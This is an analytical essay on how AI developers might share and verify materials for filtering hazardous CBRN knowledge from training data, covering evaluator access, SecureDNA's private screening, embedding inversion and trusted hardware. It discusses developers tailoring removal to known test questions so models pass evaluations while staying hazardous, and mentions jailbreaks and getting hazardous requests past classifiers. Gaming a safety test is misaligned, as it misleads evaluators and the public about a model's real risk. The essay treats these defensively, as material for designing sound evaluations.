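Leading developers already have a channel they might use to share removal materials. In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to exchange confidential safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as narrow in scope.

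The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate models, and this category includes details of who might be responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also lists the permitted uses of the information, which include evaluating models, improving safeguards and making model development safer.

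Some removal materials clearly fall under the agreement. A test result showing that a filtered model can still help with a weapon describes a capability of concern, and a way of getting hazardous requests past a classifier is a vulnerability. Test questions probably fall under it too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the forum has used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both good and bad uses.

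Target lists and seed corpora are harder to fit into the three categories, which all concern AI models, because they describe knowledge in the world. A member could argue that a list of hazardous papers is information "about capabilities related to" CBRN threats, because it identifies the knowledge a model would need. If so, using the list to filter training data would probably count as safer model development. But the forum's public descriptions do not mention target lists, blocklists or seed corpora, so members would be wise to agree in writing on whether they are covered before anyone sends one. The forum does plan to share materials that are too hazardous to publish, which suggests that members might agree to include them.

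Competition law is another reason for written terms, since a regulator might ask why rival companies had agreed to remove the same knowledge from their products. The forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, but its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

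The larger gap is that six of the ten developers in the BioTIER tests are outside the forum, including DeepSeek and Mistral, whose latest tested models refused few of the restricted prompts. The forum intends to try sharing with other leading developers. For removal materials, it would make sense to start with test results and simplified indicators, and to send a full list only if these are not enough.

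### The evaluator's problem

Developers who remove knowledge from a model will want to cite the removal in its *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They must show that the target list covers the hazards that matter, that the filter removed the listed material from the training data, that the finished model lacks the knowledge, and that an attacker could not easily restore it.

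An outside evaluator can hardly check the first two steps without knowing what the developer removed. But a developer that knows the evaluator's test can prepare for it, perhaps without meaning to cheat. It could remove the few documents that answer the test questions and leave hundreds of equally dangerous ones in place. The model would then pass the test while remaining almost as hazardous as before.

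Steph Guerra of RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the whole process of making a biological weapon, because someone would have to build one. A safety case therefore has to rely on inspecting the removal and questioning the model, which evaluators can do in four main ways.

| Option | What it can show | What it cannot show | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
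| Full disclosure | Gaps in the list, hazardous text the filter missed, harmless text it removed | Hazards that neither side thought of | A complete copy of the list |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | The same, within the time and files allowed | That the developer used those files in training | What the inspectors remember |
| Held-out questions from the evaluator | Whether the model can answer questions its developer has not seen | Why it fails, or what else it knows | The questions, once the developer's servers have processed them |
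| Government test with cleared staff | Whether the model knows or can work out classified facts | Anything that outsiders can verify | Classified questions, and the model itself |

**Full disclosure** lets an evaluator look for missing topics and measure the filter's errors. The list alone is not enough to measure errors. In the invented collection, the classifier missed 100 hazardous documents among 9.9 million others, or about one in 99,000. An evaluator choosing documents at random would have to read nearly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. With the classifier's scores, the evaluator can start with the documents that only just passed, where mistakes are most likely.

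Sharing a list with an evaluator adds another holder who could leak it. If the developer and the evaluator each have a 1% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of one over five years roughly doubles, to 9.6%. An evaluator who works for eight developers may hold eight lists, which a thief could steal in one break-in. Someone who has studied the developer's list may also find it harder to think of hazards missing from it.

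Inspection on the developer's premises avoids making an extra copy of the list. An evaluator can read the list, run the filter on sample documents and leave with only the error rates. The developer could also let the evaluator fine-tune the filtered model on the real seed corpus, to test how quickly someone who stole it could restore the knowledge. An evaluator who wanted to run this test elsewhere would have to take a copy of the corpus or assemble their own, and would then have to guard hazardous material.

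A developer chooses what to show during an inspection, so it could present a thorough list and train the model with a weaker one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by comparing the list they are shown with records made during training, or by recording a digital fingerprint of the list before training begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would work even against deception. A single visit to read a list falls nearer the bottom of that range.

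Developers may cite security as a reason to restrict such visits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce that RUSI, a British security think tank, set up to examine the risks of giving evaluators access. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, the resulting recommendations include giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, without letting security concerns block important tests. For removal materials, this could mean showing one inspector the virology section and another the filter's error rates, and letting neither take files away.

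**Held-out questions** test the model directly, and the evaluator writes them without seeing the target list, so they can reveal hazards that the developer never considered. They are more independent than WMDP's withheld questions, which came from the same project as the public ones. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, is available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. This access makes the test useful for tracking a model's progress, but weaker evidence in a safety case, because a developer can read the questions first.

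A model may score low on held-out questions because it never learned the knowledge, because it is weak in general, or because it refuses to give answers it could give. Frequent refusals by a pre-release model limited what SecureBio's testers could conclude from a protein design task. An evaluator therefore needs a version of the model without refusal training. A similar model trained on unfiltered data would also help, because the evaluator could attribute a gap between the two models' scores to the filter.

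Small tests also miss small amounts of knowledge. On 200 questions with four possible answers, a model that guesses will score 25% on average, give or take about 6 percentage points. A model that knew 16 of the answers and guessed the rest would average 31%, which is still within the range of guessing. Those 16 answers might be the most dangerous ones. Questions that require a written answer are better because guessing rarely works, but a model that fails all 200 could still answer up to about 1.5% of similar questions.

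Held-out questions are also hard to reuse. If the developer hosts the model, the questions pass through its servers, where staff could save them and use them to prepare the next model. An evaluator can avoid this by running the model on machines the developer cannot monitor, but the developer must then trust the evaluator with the model's weights. Otherwise, the evaluator should replace the questions after each test, which means paying experts to write new ones.

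**A government body with cleared staff** can test for knowledge that private evaluators are not allowed to hold. When the NNSA tested Claude, NNSA staff could compare its answers with classified facts about nuclear weapons. A private evaluator could write questions only from public sources, and might not recognise a correct answer to a more dangerous question. For nuclear weapons, a government test is therefore probably the only way to support the claim that a model lacks the most sensitive knowledge.

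The public, and to some extent the developer, must take the result on trust. An agency may be able to say that a model failed but not which answers were dangerous, which makes the problem hard to fix. The indicators that Anthropic received are one way around this problem, because they turned secret findings into advice that its engineers could use. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing high-level findings in general, but accepts that a finding that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish. A safety case could then state only that a test took place and what the overall result was.

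A developer can combine these options, but the evaluator should finish writing its questions before any of its staff see the target list. An evaluator who has read the list will tend to test what is on it. A second team can then inspect the list and the filter on the developer's premises. If the model answers a held-out question correctly, the two teams can work out together whether the list omitted the topic or the filter missed the documents. They only need to tell the developer which topic to fix.

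## Screening and comparing lists without revealing them

An inspector who reads a list will remember some of it, even without taking any files away. Cryptographic methods let one party apply a list, or compare it with another party's list, while the other party learns only the result. In *private set intersection*, two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing about the rest. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) mentions the names of suspected terrorists as one kind of entry. Two developers could in principle compare their target lists this way, and a related method would let one of them screen documents against a list it cannot read.

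### Why plain hashing fails

The simplest way to disguise a list is to replace each entry with a *hash*, a code that a public formula computes from the entry. Nobody can calculate the entry from the code, but the same entry always produces the same code, so anyone can check a guess by hashing it and looking for a match.

Germany's agency for media harmful to young people used hashes to hide its list of unsuitable websites, which search engines and home routers used for blocking. In July 2014 an anonymous hacker published the list of about 3,000 sites. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, the hacker describes working out the agency's formula in about two evenings by testing sites that seemed certain to be on the list. The hacker then collected long lists of web domains over several months and checked them. Kyle Drake, whose company hosted the published list, pointed out in Motherboard's *Germany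 is threatening the new Geocities over a secret censorship list* that the only possible entries were existing websites.

The authorities asked Drake's company to take the list down, and it complied under protest, according to Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014). The hacker had offered to replace any address that led to child abuse material with its hash, although the hack had just shown that hashing gives addresses little protection.

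Published papers are as easy to guess as websites. In the invented collection of 10 million documents, a computer that hashes a million titles a second could test every title in ten seconds. A formula that took a second per title would raise this to 116 days on one processor, but would slow the developer's own filter just as much. Hashing protects unpublished text much better, because nobody is likely to guess the exact wording of a whole document.

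### How SecureDNA screens orders

SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss non-profit foundation, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of controlled sequences. Customers want to keep their orders private because they may contain trade secrets. The foundation wants to keep the database private because its contents would help people evade the screening. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how the system keeps both private.

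To build the database, SecureDNA cuts each controlled sequence into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 DNA letters, or of 20 amino acids. For some windows, it adds as many as 10 million variants that might still work biologically. It then deletes every window that also occurs in a harmless sequence.

Plain hashes of these windows would be easy to crack. A genome of 30,000 letters contains only about 30,000 windows of each length, so an attacker could hash all the published genomes and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the formula would prevent this only if the attacker did not have the key. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to neither the DNA manufacturer nor the database, and divides it among five separate key servers. Screening an order takes six steps:

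1. The customer sends the order to the manufacturer, whose software cuts it into windows.
2. The software converts each window *s* into a mathematical value M(*s*), disguises it by raising it to a random power β, and sends the result to at least three key servers.
3. Each key server raises the disguised value to a power based on its own share of the key *k*, and sends it back.
4. The software combines the replies and removes β, which leaves M(*s*)ᵏ.
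5. The software sends this code to the database server, which stores M(*d*)ᵏ for every window *d* on the list and looks for an identical code.
6. The database server replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of the check.

The disguise works because the powers can be applied in any order. Raising M(*s*) to the power β, then to *k*, then to 1/β gives the same result as raising it to *k* alone.

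Three servers can use a key that none of them has. Suppose, for example, that the key is 7. The administrator picks a curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each of five servers one point on it, so their shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three servers can recover the key by taking three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third: 30 − 45 + 22 = 7. Two shares alone are consistent with every possible key. According to Baum and colleagues' 2024 preprint, SecureDNA's servers do this arithmetic on the powers themselves, with far larger numbers, so the complete key never appears on any machine during screening. The servers also replace the shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three of them within that time.

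| Party | Information it receives | Information hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The decision | The list |
| Manufacturer | The order, the decision, and which parts match publicly known controlled sequences | Entries that no order has matched |
| Key servers | Disguised values and the number of requests | The order, the list and the final codes |
| Database server | Final codes, the length of the order, and which codes match | The sequences behind the codes |

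The preprint claims that "by design, no one" knows the full list. This seems too strong, because somebody has to choose the entries, and an outside analysis of the system includes a curator who fills the plain-text database. The 2026 paper claims more cautiously that no single party *needs* to know the list. At the time of the preprint, every entry was a publicly known hazard, so the secrecy mainly protected the choice of windows and variants.

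A typical SecureDNA check finishes sooner than most web pages load. The manufacturer's software handles about 1,100 DNA letters a second on one processor thread. In one demonstration, the system screened 40 million letters in under ten minutes, and the customer's computing cost 61 cents. SecureDNA's current servers could screen more than 4 trillion letters a year.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and fragments that customers had ordered. It flagged 0.57% of them and recommended refusing 0.27%. Thirty of the refusals were false alarms, about one in 5,000 of the sequences tested, and all thirty involved strains or mutants missing from the public database of known sequences. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the test. These are the developers' own results, and known sequences are easier to detect than ones altered to evade detection.

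### What repeated queries reveal

Anyone who can submit orders can learn whether a particular sequence is on the list, so SecureDNA limits the number of queries. How well a limit works depends on how much the attacker already knows. Someone limited to 10,000 queries a day would need nearly three years to test all 10 million documents in the invented collection. But an attacker with a good classifier could first test the 94,000 documents it flagged, which would take ten days.

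*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an outside review, describes a way around SecureDNA's limits. The servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them, so an attacker who controlled a corrupted server could have sent queries in a manufacturer's name and would probably have learned some entries. The researchers demonstrated the attack but rated the risk as low, partly because monitoring would eventually reveal the extra traffic. SecureDNA fixed the problem in version 1.1.0. The cryptography itself was sound, but the attack shows that weaknesses in the surrounding system can still expose a list.

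SecureDNA's team told the researchers that keeping the list secret was not very important, because most known hazards are already described publicly. The team thinks secrecy matters mainly for the few new hazards not yet widely known. It also replaces the variants regularly, which makes it harder to discover which are on the list but does not protect the original sequences. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if secrecy were not required. The team's argument is weaker for an expert target list, because the most valuable entries on such a list are the ones missing from public lists.

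### From DNA to text

A developer could afford to use SecureDNA's method on text. If a token costs as much to check as a DNA letter, screening the 550 billion tokens used for each *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $8,400. This would take SecureDNA's servers about seven weeks at full capacity. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens would take them five years, so a large developer would need to pay for more servers.

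A bigger problem is that the developer learns which of its documents match. A DNA manufacturer sees few orders for controlled sequences, so it learns little about the list. But a developer whose training data include most of the scientific literature would find nearly every published paper on the list by running the filter. Query limits could not prevent this, because honest filtering involves hundreds of billions of queries. The method would therefore protect the developer's data from the list's owner much better than the list from the developer.

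Exact matching also misses paraphrases. If a filter looks for identical runs of eight words, changing one word in every eight evades it. SecureDNA can predict some of the changes that leave a sequence working, but nobody can list all the ways to reword a paragraph. A filter looking for the original wording would probably miss most of the rewritten papers on which *Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier. Exact matching is good enough to find copies of known papers, particularly if both sides use standard publication numbers. Methods such as the one in *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) also match entries that are close but not identical, which could catch small changes in wording.

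A filter can recognise paraphrases by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The owner of a target list could share only its entries' embeddings, and a developer could remove any document with a similar embedding. But embeddings do not hide the text well. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. In its best setting, the model recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Morris and colleagues recommend guarding embeddings as carefully as the original data.

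Later attacks need less preparation or work on newer systems. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the main meaning of texts without training a separate model for each kind of embedding. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested two commercial embedding services and an older open model on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a paper's title. Ignoring capital letters, they recovered these shares of the texts exactly:

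| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, the older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These figures come from one attack method and one training run for each model, and repetitive wording may have made the health prompts easier to recover. Whole papers are probably much harder to reconstruct, but an attacker needs only the title to find a published one. As with plain hashes, an attacker can also compute embeddings of published papers and look for matches. Guessing is easier with embeddings, because a guess on roughly the right subject produces similar numbers, while a wrong guess at a hash gives no hint.

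### Secret classifiers in protected hardware

A list's owner could instead run a secret classifier on the developer's data inside a *trusted execution environment*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such an environment as a chip feature that shields a running program from everything else on the computer. The chip encrypts the data in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check the program before they send anything. Hashing works well here because the program is not secret.

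In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such hardware to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, with secret questions. No model had processed the questions, which came from the AILuminate safety benchmark and included some on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Google loaded the model's weights onto a protected Nvidia chip in its cloud. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, loaded the questions onto the same chip, then decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a similar test with its own questions. An earlier pilot in 2024, involving the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, had used only GPT-2, a small and long-outdated model, and five rows of a dataset.

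Trask and colleagues found that protected hardware slowed the computation by less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. But the protection was incomplete. AVERI accepted that it could not confirm all of Google's code was safe, because some of it was proprietary. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the chip's operating system exactly to check it against the signed hash. Google also owned the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the report on which software was running, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. An independent cloud company and verifier would make such a test more convincing, although both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

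A similar arrangement could run a secret classifier over training data, with the classifier in place of the model and documents in place of the questions, though neither pilot did this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a related design for a model that scores grant applications. A classifier is usually much smaller than a chatbot, so a single chip could run it, and a developer with a large corpus could use many chips in parallel.

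The hardware can hide a classifier's weights, but a developer that gets back a decision for each document still learns which ones the classifier flags as hazardous. The developer could also use those decisions to train a copy of the classifier. Training the model inside the hardware too would keep the decisions hidden, but this would need a very large number of protected chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may give auditors too little information when training uses so many.

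Protected hardware therefore seems better suited to auditing a filter than to replacing one. An evaluator could run a secret classifier over data a developer has already filtered, and release only the number of documents it flags. If the classifier found 200 hazardous documents in a sample of a million, both sides would know the filter had let some through, but the developer would not know which. The developer could then improve the filter and ask for another check. The evaluator would need to know how often the classifier flags harmless documents, because 200 false alarms would produce the same total.

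### Estimating what two lists leave out

Two list holders can also look for gaps without showing each other their lists, but they have to decide how much the comparison should reveal. The survey *Federated Analytics* (2023) describes methods that reveal the combined contents of several lists, for uses such as pooling blacklists. Pooling target lists this way would create a larger list in several places. Revealing only the shared entries is safer, though each holder would learn which of its entries another group of experts also considered dangerous. The safest option is to reveal only how many entries the lists share.

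That number is enough for a rough estimate of how much both lists have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark and release some, catch a second batch, and see how many of those have marks. Suppose that one list has 400 entries, another has 300, and 240 are on both. The first list contains 240 of the second list's 300 entries, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all hazardous items, there must be 500 in total:

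*estimated total = entries on the first list × entries on the second list ÷ entries on both = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500*

The second list would then cover 60% of the total. Together the lists have 460 different entries, so about 40 hazardous items are on neither. The random error is small, about 18 items either way.

This margin is misleading if the lists are not independent, and they rarely will be. Suppose there are actually 1,000 hazardous items, but both groups of experts worked only from the same public reviews, which mention 500 of them. The first group found 80% of those 500 and the second found 60%, so the lists could still have 240 entries in common. The estimate would again be 500, although the first list covers only 40% of the hazards. The overlap cannot be used to estimate how many items neither group could have found. Two developers who asked the same language model to draft their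 lists would have the same problem.

The holders can partly correct for this by setting aside entries that appear on public control lists. Suppose 200 of the 240 shared entries come from those lists, and neither holder has any other entries from them. The remaining lists have 200 and 100 entries, with 40 in common, which suggests 500 hazards beyond the public ones. Adding the 200 public entries gives 700, so the first list's estimated coverage falls from 80% to about 57%. Better still, the two groups could work from different material. For example, one could search the literature while the other starts from ways an attack might happen.

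Other problems make coverage look worse than it is. Two groups may disagree about what counts as hazardous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind test in which DNA screening tools generally agreed, but some of the remaining disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern. Exact matching can also miss shared entries, such as when one list cites a preprint and the other cites the journal version. If exact matching missed 40 of the 240 shared entries, the estimated total would rise to 600 and the first list's apparent coverage would fall to 67%. The groups could prevent much of this error by agreeing on definitions and publication numbers beforehand.

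Counts can also leak entries if the holders repeat the comparison. *AnonPSI* (2023) describes how a party that chooses its sets carefully can use a series of overlap counts to work out whether particular items are on the other list. Totals from a secret classifier carry a similar risk if a developer can choose each batch of documents. Both holders should therefore fix their lists before the comparison, set a minimum list size, and allow only one count. If they want to treat public entries separately, they can agree in advance on a few counts.
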